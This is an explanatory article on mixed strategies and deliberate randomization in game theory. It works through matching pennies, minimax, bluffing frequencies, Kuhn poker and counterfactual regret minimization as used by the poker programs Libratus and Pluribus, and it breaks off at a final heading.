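# Deliberate randomization and mixed strategies in AI game play

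## Why some games reward a player who randomizes

In game theory, a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action open to a player, who draws an action at random using those probabilities each time a choice comes up. Mixed strategies matter wherever an opponent can gain by guessing the next move. Tax offices audit at random so that evaders cannot plan around them, shops hold sales at irregular times, and poker players bluff with some hands and not others. Poker programs such as Libratus, which beat four professionals at two-player poker in 2017, and its successor Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, compute probabilities for each situation and then draw an action from them. In contrast, Foster (2026) found in *Do Language Models Mix?* that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, often work out suitable probabilities and then play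 one action almost every time. Whether that is a weakness depends on how much a player gains by randomizing, which very small games can show.

### Two games that punish a predictable player

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal their coins at the same time. If the coins match, the player called Even wins a penny from the player called Odd. If they differ, Odd wins a penny from Even.

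Suppose Even always plays heads and Odd knows it. Odd plays tails and wins a penny every round. Always playing tails is no better for Even. A cleverer rule, such as alternating or copying Odd's last move, doesn't help either, because it still determines which side Even plays each round, and an opponent who knows the rule can predict Even's move.

If Even tosses her coin instead of placing it, the coins match half the time whatever Odd does, so Even's average result is zero. Odd gains nothing from knowing exactly how she plays. Rock-paper-scissors works the same way. A player who chooses each of the three actions with probability one third will, on average, win a third of the rounds, tie a third and lose a third against any opponent. When Facebook AI (2019) announced Pluribus, it used this mix as its example of a strategy that cannot lose. That is true on average, though a bad run is still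 possible. However, the equal mix cannot win on average either. Against somebody who always plays Rock, it breaks even, while always playing Paper would win every round.

The right probabilities can be unequal. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner takes two points instead of one whenever either player has chosen Scissors. Against the equal mix, an opponent can play Rock every time, winning two points in a third of the rounds and losing one point in another third, for an average gain of a third of a point per round. The mix that nobody can beat on average is 40 percent Rock, 40 percent Paper and 20 percent Scissors, because it makes each of the opponent's moves break even. The opponent's Rock breaks even only if Paper is twice as common as Scissors in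 the mix, Paper only if Rock is twice as common as Scissors, and Scissors only if Rock and Paper are equally common.

### The terms, and von Neumann's theorem

A pure strategy is a rule that picks one definite action in each situation. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Pure strategies are also mixed strategies, with all the probability on one pure strategy. Bonanno's *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the traditional interpretation, in which the player lets a random device choose. For example, a player who wants to take an action one third of the time can roll a die and take the action on a 1 or a 2.

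Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the opponent's given strategy. For example, Odd's best response to "always heads" is "always tails". At least one best response to any fixed mix is pure, because the payoff of a mix is an average of its actions' payoffs, and an average cannot exceed its largest term.

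A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whichever sides the coins show, one player would have done better by showing the other side. Its only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

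Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is how much a best-responding opponent earns against the strategy beyond what equilibrium play would allow. If Even plays heads 60 percent of the time, Odd answers with tails every round, wins 0.6 and loses 0.4, and so earns a fifth of a penny per round. If Even always plays heads, her exploitability is a full penny. For a whole set of strategies π, one for each of N players, Brown and colleagues take the average of what each player could earn by switching to a best response while the others stay put:

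$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\pi_i'}\,v_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})$$

Here $v_i$ is player i's expected payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other players' strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, the quantity is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

The result that makes all this useful is older than Nash's. Imagine that the players of matching pennies must announce their strategies in turn, and that only pure strategies count. If Even announces first, the most she can secure is a loss of one penny. If Odd announces first, Even wins one. The gap of two pennies is the advantage of knowing the other player's choice. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing closes the gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions:

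$$\max_{x}\min_{y}\sum_{i,j}x_i\,y_j\,a_{ij}\;=\;\min_{y}\max_{x}\sum_{i,j}x_i\,y_j\,a_{ij}\;=\;v$$

In this formula, x and y are the two players' mixes, and $a_{ij}$ is what the first player wins when she takes action i and her opponent takes action j. On the left, the first player reveals her probabilities and the opponent chooses the reply that is worst for her. On the right, the opponent reveals his probabilities and she chooses her best reply. Von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem that both orders give the first player the same amount, v, called the value of the game. The value of matching pennies is zero.

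Jiren Zhu explains in The Gradient's *Libratus* (2018) that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, and that in each one, both players use a mix of strategies with the best guaranteed result. A player can therefore aim for such a mix without knowing who her opponent is or predicting what he will do. This guarantee does not hold in games with three or more players.

### A game with one large prize

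In the games so far, both players face the same sort of payoffs, which hides the strangest feature of mixed equilibria. The lopsided game below makes it visible. Goeree and Holt (2001) tried this game on human subjects in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, and Foster later used it to test language models. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's, and k is any number greater than 1.

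| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Row does better in Top-Left and Bottom-Right, and Column does better in the other two cells. No pair of pure strategies is stable. From Top-Left, Column would switch to Right, then Row to Bottom, then Column back to Left, and then Row back to Top.

Now let k be 8. In equilibrium, Row does not favor Top, although most people first think it should because the big prize is there. One rule is enough to find the equilibrium.

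In equilibrium, every action a player uses with positive probability earns her the same expected payoff. This is called the indifference condition, and Bonanno's textbook sketches the proof. If one action in the mix earned more than another, the player could do better by shifting probability from the worse action to the better one. Her mix would then not be a best response, so the players would not be in equilibrium.

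Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column's two actions earn

- Left: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − p
- Right: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 + p

and these are equal only when p = 1/2. Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row's two actions earn

- Top: q × k + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 + (k − 1)q
- Bottom: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − q

and these are equal only when kq = 1, so q = 1/k.

Row therefore plays Top half the time whatever the prize k is, because Row's mix depends only on Column's payoffs, which do not include k. When k changes, only Column's mix changes, even though Column's own payoffs stay the same.

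| Prize k | Row plays Top | Column plays Left | Row earns | Column earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.875 | 1.5 |

In equilibrium, the opponent's payoffs determine a player's mix. Nearly everyone finds this backwards at first, and in experiments with the game, both people and language models have chased their own prize. If Row plays Top three times in four with k at 8, Column earns 1.75 from Right and 1.25 from Left, so he always plays Right. Row then never gets the big prize and averages 1.25, compared with 1.875 in equilibrium. Even in equilibrium, the prize adds only exactly half a point to Row's average, however large it is, because the players land in the top-left cell with probability 1/2 × 1/k.

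When k is 2, the payoffs in every cell add up to 3, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. For any larger k it is not, and von Neumann's theorem no longer applies. Row's equal mix still stops Column from earning more than 1.5, but it does not guarantee Row her 1.875. The mix leaves Column indifferent between his moves, and if he always played Right, she would average only 1.5. To guarantee herself 1.875 she would have to play Top one time in eight, and Column could then earn 1.875 himself by always playing Left. Row therefore needs different mixes to limit Column's earnings and to protect her own, whereas in a zero-sum game the same mix does both. Exploitability, as defined above, refers to the opponent's gain.

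A player who mixes may also give some actions zero probability. An action that earns less than another whatever the opponent does is not played in any equilibrium, so one can remove it before solving. In an example in Bonanno's textbook, one player starts with four actions and the other with three. Removing such actions one after another leaves each player with two. The indifference condition then gives probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5 for the first player's remaining actions, and 2/3 and 1/3 for the second's.

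### If the actions earn the same, why mix?

The indifference condition raises an old puzzle about why Row should randomize at all. If Column plays Left with probability 1/k, Top and Bottom earn Row the same payoff on average, so she could play Top every time and lose nothing.

Bonanno's textbook illustrates the puzzle with a small auction. Two people submit sealed bids for a painting, either 100 or 200 dollars, and a fair coin settles ties. The first bidder wants the painting and would prefer to pay less for it. The second is somewhat spiteful and also cares how much the first one pays. The auction has the same structure as matching pennies, because the first bidder does best when the bids are the same and the second does best when they differ. In equilibrium, each bids 100 half the time. When the second bidder does this, the first bidder's expected payoff is 17.5 (in units of utility, the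 textbook's measure of satisfaction) whether she bids 100, bids 200, or mixes the two in any proportion, so she has no reason of her own to randomize.

She randomizes because her rival could exploit a predictable bid. A pure choice does her no harm until he learns it. If she settles on 100 and the second bidder finds out, he bids 200 every time, and her payoff falls from 17.5 to 10. As long as she keeps to the equal mix, learning her strategy doesn't help him.

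In the doubled-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors, a best response can earn almost the same as an equilibrium strategy against the current opponent but risk losing much more if that opponent adapts. Brown and colleagues imagine a program whose opponent plays Rock 40.01 percent of the time, Paper 39.99 percent and Scissors 20 percent, which is very close to the unbeatable mix. The program plays Paper every time, a best response that gains an average of one ten-thousandth of a point per round. An opponent who anticipates this can play Scissors and take two points per round.

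The standard reason for randomizing is concealment, which *Mixed Extensions of decision-form games* (2011) lists among the motives for mixing. The paper also gives another interpretation, in which a mixed strategy describes what one player believes about the other, whether or not either is trying to hide anything. John Harsanyi made this interpretation precise in 1973. Suppose each player's payoffs vary a little from occasion to occasion in ways that only that player can see. Each player can then follow a pure strategy, choosing the best action given those private variations, and still appear to the opponent to be choosing at random with the equilibrium probabilities.

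Harsanyi's result weakens the case for deliberate randomization, but a player still needs to be unpredictable, so something that decides the player's action must be hidden from the opponent. For a person, that might be a passing mood. A deterministic computer program will make the same move in the same position with the same inputs, so it needs another source of unpredictability.

### A public policy and a private draw

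A player who randomizes with the right probabilities is safe even if an opponent knows those probabilities, as long as the opponent doesn't know which action comes next.

Brown and colleagues build their whole method on this distinction. They assume that every player knows every other player's policy (the usual word in machine learning for a strategy), including the algorithm that produces it, but not how the other players' random draws come out. In programming terms, the players do not know each other's random seeds, which are the numbers a computer's random number generator starts from. One argument for treating the policy as public, though it may seem very generous to the opponent, is that an adversary who plays long enough will eventually work the policy out.

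They support the idea with a thought experiment. In a simple card game, each player holds one private card out of 52 and chooses on each turn to fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players cannot see even their own cards. On her turn, a player tells everyone the probability with which she would fold, call or raise for each of the 52 cards she might hold, which makes 156 probabilities in total. A referee who can see her card then draws her action at random, using the probabilities she announced for that card.

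Brown and colleagues point out that this game is strategically identical to the original. A player who has chosen her probabilities well can announce them, provided her card and the draw stay hidden.

It also follows that one cannot judge a mix from a single decision. Brown and colleagues consider a program that outputs the policy "100 percent Rock" in the doubled-stakes game. They note that this is fine as long as the program outputs that policy 40 percent of the time and the opponent cannot tell when. To the opponent, a program that draws a pure strategy at random is equivalent to one that draws an action at random.

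Chess players have little reason to randomize. Both players see the whole board, and each replies only after seeing the other's move, so a player would give nothing away by announcing her move a minute early. Every position has a definite value under best play, and a player who always picks a move leading to the best available value is following a pure strategy that no opponent can exploit. Facebook AI explained that a good chess move is good whatever the probability of playing it, while the value of a poker bluff depends on how often the player bluffs, because opponents soon call somebody who always does.

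For the same reason, a program cannot find a mix by looking ahead as chess programs do. A chess program values the position each move leads to and picks the move with the highest value. In the doubled-stakes game, the positions after Rock, Paper and Scissors are all worth zero in equilibrium, so comparing them does not give the program the mix of 40, 40 and 20 percent.

Hidden information separates the two kinds of game, and simultaneous play is only one way to hide it. In Brown and colleagues' version, the first player moves before the second, who does not see the move. If the second player could see it, he would win every round, however the first player randomized. Hidden information does not always call for mixing, since a player whose best action is the same whatever the opponent does should take that action. Mixing helps when each player's best action depends on what the other does,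 and neither knows the other's action when choosing.

### Two steps that can fail separately

Playing a mixed strategy well therefore takes two steps. The player has to choose the mix, meaning the right probabilities, and then draw from it, producing unpredictable actions that follow those probabilities. Foster tests language models on the two steps separately, because failure at either one can look like the same bad play.

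In matching pennies, a player can lose by choosing the wrong probabilities or by carrying out the right ones predictably. Suppose Even, who wins when the pennies match, randomizes perfectly but plays heads 60 percent of the time. She loses an average of a fifth of a penny per round to an opponent who always plays tails. Now suppose she chooses the correct 50 percent but alternates heads and tails. Over a hundred rounds she plays exactly fifty of each, so counting her plays would not reveal the mistake, but an opponent who notices the alternation can win every round from then on.

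## How a program computes the right probabilities

A poker player who bets only her good hands lets her opponents know when to fold, so she has to bluff some of the time. In a simple situation, she can use the indifference condition and a little algebra to work out how often to bluff. Real poker is far too large for that, so programs approach the answer by playing against themselves.

### How often to bluff

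Suppose two players are in the last round of betting, with P dollars in the pot. The bettor knows whether her hand will win or lose, but her opponent does not. If she checks, the better hand takes the pot. If she bets b dollars, her opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in b dollars. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, call this game Basic Endgame and give an example of five-card stud that comes close to it.

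She should always bet a winning hand, since a bet can only add to what she wins. The two remaining unknowns are how often she should bet a losing hand and how often he should call.

Let x be the share of her bets that are bluffs. If the opponent folds, he gains nothing and loses nothing more. If he calls, he wins the pot and her bet with probability x and loses b dollars otherwise. He is indifferent when

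$$x(P+b)=(1-x)\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{b}{P+2b}$$

Now let c be how often he calls. With a losing hand, she gets nothing by checking. A bluff wins her P dollars when he folds and costs her b dollars when he calls. She is indifferent when

$$(1-c)\,P=c\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{P}{P+b}$$

When the bet equals the pot, one third of her bets should be bluffs and he should call half the time. Larger bets go with more bluffs and fewer calls:

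| Size of bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the opponent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the pot | 1/6 | 4/5 |
| Half the pot | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| The pot | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Twice the pot | 2/5 | 1/3 |

The magazine Card Player prints a similar chart and suggests that readers memorize it.

Suppose the pot is 100 dollars, the bet is 100 dollars, and the bettor's hand wins one time in four. Friedman's *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971) shows that she should bluff with one sixth of her losing hands. In 24 hands, she would bet all 6 winners and 3 of the 18 losers, so a third of her bets would be bluffs. Against correct calling, she averages 37.50 dollars per hand. If she never bluffed, an opponent who noticed would fold to every bet, and she would average only 25 dollars. If she bluffed with every losing hand, he would call every time, and she would lose an average of 25 dollars.

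Her bluffs earn nothing on average against an opponent who calls half the time. Bluffing still makes her money because it gives him a reason to call when she has the better hand.

Both players mix only if the bettor has enough losing hands. If she bets the pot and her hand wins more than two thirds of the time, bluffs will be less than a third of her bets even if she bluffs with every losing hand. She should then always bet, and her opponent should always fold. Ferguson and Ferguson point out that the opponent must check for this before he uses the formula for his calling frequency, because the formula depends only on the pot and the bet.

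### Kuhn poker

In Basic Endgame, only one player has private information, but Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) gives each player a hidden card in a game small enough to solve completely by hand.

The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts one chip in the pot and takes one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player 1 either passes or bets one chip. If she bets, Player 2 can call or fold. If she passes, he can pass or bet. If he bets, she can call or fold. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot.

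A player should never call a bet with the 1, which cannot win, or fold the 3, which cannot lose. The equilibrium probabilities for all the choices are below, where g can be any number from 0 to 1.

| Card | Player 1 to open | Player 1 after passing and facing a bet | Player 2 after a pass | Player 2 facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bets with probability g/3 | folds | bets with probability 1/3 | folds |
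| 2 | passes | calls with probability g/3 + 1/3 | passes | calls with probability 1/3 |
| 3 | bets with probability g | calls | bets | calls |

Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy. Player 1 has a range of them, because she can choose how often to bet the 3, but that choice fixes her other probabilities. If she always bets the 3, she must bluff with the 1 a third of the time and call with the 2 two thirds of the time. If she never bets the 3, she must never bluff with the 1, and she must call with the 2 a third of the time.

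These numbers follow from the formulas from Basic Endgame. The pot holds two chips and the bet is one, so a quarter of the bets should be bluffs and the other player should call two thirds of the time. A player holding the 2 knows that the opponent is equally likely to hold the 1 or the 3. After a pass, Player 2 always bets with the 3 and bets with the 1 a third of the time, so a quarter of those bets are bluffs. When Player 1 bluffs with the 1, Player 2 is equally likely to hold the 2 or the 3. He calls with the 2 a third of the time and always calls with the 3, so he calls two thirds of the time overall.

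In equilibrium, Player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn attributed this to her having to act first. He also found that bluffing depends heavily on the stakes. If the bet is twice as large as the opening contribution, neither player bluffs in equilibrium, and the game is even.

Even in Kuhn's three-card game, Player 1 has 27 pure strategies and Player 2 has 64. To solve it, Kuhn first discarded those that were never better than some alternative, which left a table of eight rows and four columns. Computers can solve such tables by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a quantity under constraints. But as The Gradient explained, the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of positions in the game. A program for real poker can't list them all, so it needs a method that improves each decision separately.

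### Regret matching

In 2000, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced regret matching, which needs only addition and division. The regret for an action is how much more it would have earned than the action the player chose, given what the opponent did. The player adds up each action's regrets over many rounds and counts any negative total as zero. In the next round, she plays each action with probability proportional to its total. If no total is above zero, she gives every action the same probability.

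*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates the method with rock-paper-scissors for one dollar a round. In the first round, the player chooses Rock and loses to Paper. Paper would have tied, so her regret for not playing it is 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. In the next round she therefore plays Paper with probability 1/3, Scissors with probability 2/3, and never Rock. The table gives Neller and Lanctot's two rounds and two more that continue the example. Each triple is in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors.

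| Round | Player's action | Opponent's action | Regrets this round | Total regrets | Mix for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Rock | −1, 0, −2 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |

After the third round, the rule sets her probability of playing Paper to 100%, which an opponent could easily exploit. Neller and Lanctot warn against using the method directly against somebody who understands it, because he could calculate which action she currently favors. Before the real match, programs instead play against themselves, using regret matching for both sides, and keep the average of all the mixes used along the way.

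The rule does not inherently favor randomness. In one of Neller and Lanctot's programs, the learner plays a million rounds against a fixed opponent who chooses Rock 40 percent of the time and Paper and Scissors 30 percent each. The learner's average strategy approaches always playing Paper, which is the best response. When both players learn, neither can settle on one action, because the other's regret for not playing the winning reply would keep growing. Their average strategies approach playing each action one third of the time.

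The players' current mixes need not converge. If both players favor Rock, both soon regret not playing Paper and shift toward it, which makes Scissors attractive, and then Rock again. They can keep cycling this way while their average mixes move closer to equilibrium.

A short argument shows why the averages work. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the two players' average mixes over many rounds, and let $\bar{u}$ be the first player's average winnings. Suppose neither player has an average regret per round above some small number ε. Then no single action would have earned the first player more than $\bar{u}+\varepsilon$ per round against the mixes her opponent used, which is the same as playing that action against his average mix. The same holds for her opponent, and in a zero-sum game his winnings are her losses, so

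$$\max_a u(a,\bar{y})\le\bar{u}+\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_b u(\bar{x},b)\ge\bar{u}-\varepsilon$$

Here a and b are the two players' actions, and u is what the first player wins. The first inequality implies that the value of the game is at most $\bar{u}+\varepsilon$. The second implies that her average mix guarantees her at least $\bar{u}-\varepsilon$, so it never leaves her more than 2ε short of the value, whatever her opponent does. The same bound holds for his average mix. As the players' regrets shrink toward zero, so does the exploitability of their average strategies. The argument does not apply to the last mix either player used.

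### Counterfactual regret minimization

In their university lecture slides *Game Theory*, Nebel and Mattmüller remark that regret matching adds nothing for one-move games, since other methods already solve them. Its advantage is that a program can apply it to each decision in a longer game. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues worked out how to do this in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), with an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization (CFR).

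A poker player can't see her opponent's cards, so she doesn't know exactly which position she is in. An information set groups all the positions that look the same to her, and she must use the same mix of actions in all of them. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, because each of the two players can hold any one of three cards and face two situations with each card. Player 1 is either opening or answering a bet, and Player 2 is answering either a pass or a bet. Each information set contains two positions, one for each card the opponent could hold.

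CFR runs regret matching separately at every information set. Some information sets come up often and others almost never, so CFR weights the results at each one by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there. It leaves out the player's own choices, as if she had deliberately steered toward that point, which is why the method is called "counterfactual". If her own choices counted, an information set she currently avoids would have a weight of zero, and CFR could never correct the mistake if avoiding it was wrong.

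For player i with information set I, the counterfactual value of a set of strategies σ is

$$v_i(\sigma,I)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi^{\sigma}_{-i}(h)\sum_{z}\pi^{\sigma}(h,z)\,u_i(z)$$

The first sum runs over the positions h that the player can't tell apart, and $\pi^{\sigma}_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to h. The second sum runs over the possible endings z, where $\pi^{\sigma}(h,z)$ is the probability of getting from h to z and $u_i(z)$ is the player's payoff at z.

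The regret for an action a is the value of always taking it at I, minus the value of the current mix. The program adds these up over T rounds and sets the next mix by regret matching:

$$R^T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[v_i(\sigma^t_{I\to a},I)-v_i(\sigma^t,I)\right]$$

$$\sigma^{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R^T(I,a),\,0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R^T(I,a'),\,0)}$$

If no regret is positive, every action gets the same probability.

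The first round of Kuhn poker shows how these sums lead to bluffing. Suppose both players start by taking each available action half the time, and Player 2 holds the 1 after Player 1 has passed. If he passes, he loses one chip. If he bets, he wins one chip when Player 1 folds and loses two when she calls. She does each half the time, so betting loses him half a chip on average. His current mix of passing and betting loses three quarters of a chip on average. The regret for betting is therefore a quarter of a chip, and the regret for passing is minus a quarter.

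The program then multiplies both figures by 1/6, the chance that he gets the 1 and she passes. Only betting has a positive total, so in the next round he bluffs with the 1 every time. That is too often, but Player 1's strategy is changing as well. If she starts calling every bet, he loses two chips when he bluffs instead of the one he would lose by passing, and his regret for passing grows. Over many rounds, his average probability of bluffing approaches one third, the figure Kuhn found by algebra. The programmer supplied the rules and the payoffs, but no instruction to bluff or randomize.

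Zinkevich and colleagues proved that lowering counterfactual regret at every information set also lowers a player's regret for the whole game. The argument about averages then applies, so self-play leads to an equilibrium. A program that saved only its last strategy would lose this guarantee. Neller and Lanctot call the role of the average the most commonly misunderstood point about CFR.

### Making large games manageable

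Basic CFR goes through every possible deal and every sequence of actions in each round of training. Monte Carlo CFR, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2009, goes through only a random sample of them. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes the version used for Libratus, which simulates one hand at a time. The program tries every action at each of one player's decisions and draws the other player's actions at random from his current mix. The players swap roles for the next hand. Each regret is only an estimate, but a hand takes far less time to process than a full round, and the errors average out over many hands.

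Brown and Sandholm also made the program skip most actions with very negative regret, which would rarely matter to good play. This made the computation about three times as fast.

Sampling alone is not enough for no-limit hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Each player combines two private cards with five shared ones, and can bet any amount up to all of her chips. The two-player version in which Libratus competed has about 10^161 decision points, too many for any computer to visit. Programs therefore group similar hands and similar bets to create an abstraction, a smaller game that keeps as much of the original's strategy as possible, and solve that instead.

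A program can group similar bets. Since a bet of 100 dollars differs little from one of 101, the program might consider only multiples of 100 and treat any other bet as the nearest multiple. Libratus mostly used bets that were simple fractions or multiples of the pot.

Some hands can share a strategy without making it worse. Before any shared cards appear, the 2 and 6 of spades play exactly like the 2 and 6 of hearts. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, count 169 different starting hands once identical ones are combined. Later in the game, too many distinct hands remain, so programs must also combine hands that are only similar. For its precomputed strategy, Libratus sorted the third betting round's 55 million possibilities into 2.5 million groups, called buckets, and the fourth round's 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. Pluribus used 200 buckets for each round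 after the first, so each bucket in the second round covered an average of 6,434 distinct situations.

All the situations in a bucket share one mix, so a change that improves play in one can make it worse in another. A king-high flush and a queen-high flush are nearly the same hand, but Brown and Sandholm note that such differences can decide who wins at the highest level. In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, Sandholm describes a further compromise, in which the program discards some information about earlier play to represent the present in more detail. The proof for CFR covers only games in which players remember everything they have seen. Even then, it gives an equilibrium of the abstract game, which may be exploitable in the real one.

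### A nearly exact solution

Heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker that people play competitively, is small enough to solve without grouping dissimilar hands. Two players bet in fixed amounts. The game still has more than 10^14 information sets, or about 10^13 after combining identical ones. In 2007, Zinkevich and colleagues could solve abstractions of it with up to 10^12 states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle.

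Eight years later, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015) that they had "essentially weakly solved" the full game. A weak solution secures the value of the game from the first deal, but it need not give the best move in positions that good play never reaches. "Essentially" refers to the small remaining error. Their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of just under 1 mbb/hand, or one thousandth of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. An opponent who played a best response to its strategy would win about one big blind per thousand hands on average.

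Cepheus used CFR+, a variant of CFR. Ordinary CFR lets an action's total regret fall far below zero. If the total reaches −50, for example, the action needs more than 50 points of new regret before the program will play it again. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after each round, so the program can play an action again as soon as it looks useful. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues proved that the change is sound in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015). A straightforward computation would have needed 262 tebibytes of storage, so they compressed the data and spread the work over 4,800 processors, which ran for 68 days.

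The solution also proved that the dealer has a significant advantage, as players had long believed. In the two-player game, the dealer acts last in every betting round except the first, so the result agrees with Kuhn's finding that acting first is a disadvantage.

### Where the guarantee stops

The argument for averaging assumes that one player's winnings are the other's losses. When that isn't true, low regret no longer ensures that the average strategies form a Nash equilibrium. For the general case, Neller and Lanctot claim only that regret matching leads to a correlated equilibrium, in which players can coordinate their actions using a shared signal such as a coin toss.

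Finding a Nash equilibrium may not be enough for a program to play such a game well. In an example from Neller and Lanctot, Monica and Gary want to spend an evening together, but she prefers a movie and he prefers football. Going together is worth 2 to the one who gets their choice and 1 to the other, and going separately is worth nothing to either. Both choosing the movie and both choosing football are equilibria, but if Monica follows the first and Gary the second, they both get nothing. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each picks their own favorite two thirds of the time and earns an average of only 2/3, less than the 1 that either would get by going to the other's favorite together. Deciding by a coin toss that both can see would earn each of them an average of 1.5.

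Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. In Kuhn poker, for example, Player 1 can use any of her equilibrium strategies and lose no more than 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

The guarantee also fails in six-player poker. Brown and Sandholm say in their account of Pluribus that CFR's average strategy might not reach an equilibrium, and that they had no theoretical reason to prefer it to the current strategy. They used Monte Carlo CFR anyway and tested Pluribus against professional players.

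## How Libratus and Pluribus randomize at the poker table

On each turn, Libratus and Pluribus find a probability for every action they could take with the hand they hold, then draw one action at random. The draw is a single line in the pseudocode Brown and Sandholm published for Pluribus. Nearly all the work is in computing the probabilities, which the programs do partly before the match and partly during the hand.

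No-limit hold'em has four betting rounds. Players first bet when they have seen only their two private cards, then bet again after the dealer turns up three shared cards, after a fourth, and after a fifth.

### A decision by Libratus

In the first two rounds, Libratus normally follows its blueprint, the strategy it computed before the match by playing against itself. Brown and Sandholm explain that during this training, the program kept a count for each action in each situation and increased the count when it drew that action. At the table, it draws actions in proportion to the counts. If the counts were 700 for raising, 200 for calling and 100 for folding, Libratus would raise with probability 0.7, call with probability 0.2 and fold with probability 0.1. The counts cover all of training, so they give the average strategy, which is the one to play according to the theory behind CFR. The proof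 doesn't quite apply to Libratus, because Libratus took shortcuts in training.

By the third round at the latest, Libratus stops drawing from the blueprint and calculates a new strategy for the rest of the hand, which Brown and Sandholm call a subgame. The blueprint groups similar hands together in the late rounds, but the new calculation treats each one separately. If the opponent then bets an amount that the calculation left out, Libratus adds that exact amount and solves the rest of the hand again, a method called nested subgame solving.

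Chess programs also calculate from the current position onward. This is harder in poker, because the right mix in one part of the game can depend on parts that the players never reach. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a coin toss that only the first player sees. She can sell the coin, which earns her 50 cents if it shows heads and costs her 50 cents if tails. Or she can play on, and the second player guesses how it landed. She loses a dollar if he is right and wins one if he is wrong.

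His best mix is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Playing on then earns her an average of 50 cents with heads and loses her an average of 50 cents with tails, the same as selling. If the two selling prices were swapped, he should guess heads three quarters of the time. He therefore needs to know the selling prices to choose his mix, even though he guesses only when she has not sold.

When Libratus solves a subgame, it assumes that for each hand the opponent might hold, she can either enter the subgame or take a fixed payoff equal to the blueprint's estimate of what the hand is worth. Libratus looks for a strategy that makes entering as unattractive as possible whatever she holds. Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one Libratus could have reached by changing its play in the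 subgames.

When Libratus first reached the third round, it used an unsafe method instead, because the safe one would have made the blueprint take up about fifty times as much storage. The unsafe method assumes that the opponent has been following the blueprint, so an opponent can exploit it by playing differently. In tests on three small poker games, the unsafe method cut exploitability from 91 to 6 mbb/hand (thousandths of a big blind per hand) in one game but raised it from 41 to 397 in another. The safe method cut it to less than a quarter in all three.

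Libratus also randomized the size of its bets. The first time it solved a subgame in a hand, it moved all its bet sizes up or down by a random percentage between 0 and 8, so a $1,000 bet could become anything from $920 to $1,080. Sandholm wrote that this made Libratus difficult to play against because opponents had to keep adjusting to bet sizes that changed after every hand.

A player can also give away her cards by how long she takes to act. The human players in the 2017 match could use such clues, so the programmers made sure that the time Libratus took to act did not depend on its private cards.

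The last part of Libratus, the self-improver, worked mostly overnight. The blueprint covered only certain bet sizes, and in the early rounds Libratus rounded any other bet to a nearby one. The professionals looked for sizes that it rounded badly. Each evening, the self-improver picked three sizes that they had used in the first round and computed proper responses to them. Brown and Sandholm report that by the end of the match, Libratus played about half of all hands with a strategy from this module. The self-improver did not model the opponents or exploit their mistakes, except through one kind of response that applied only when a player had made the same bet eight times in a row in the same situation. Libratus rarely used that response because the professionals changed their bet sizes almost every day.

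### Why cutting small probabilities can help

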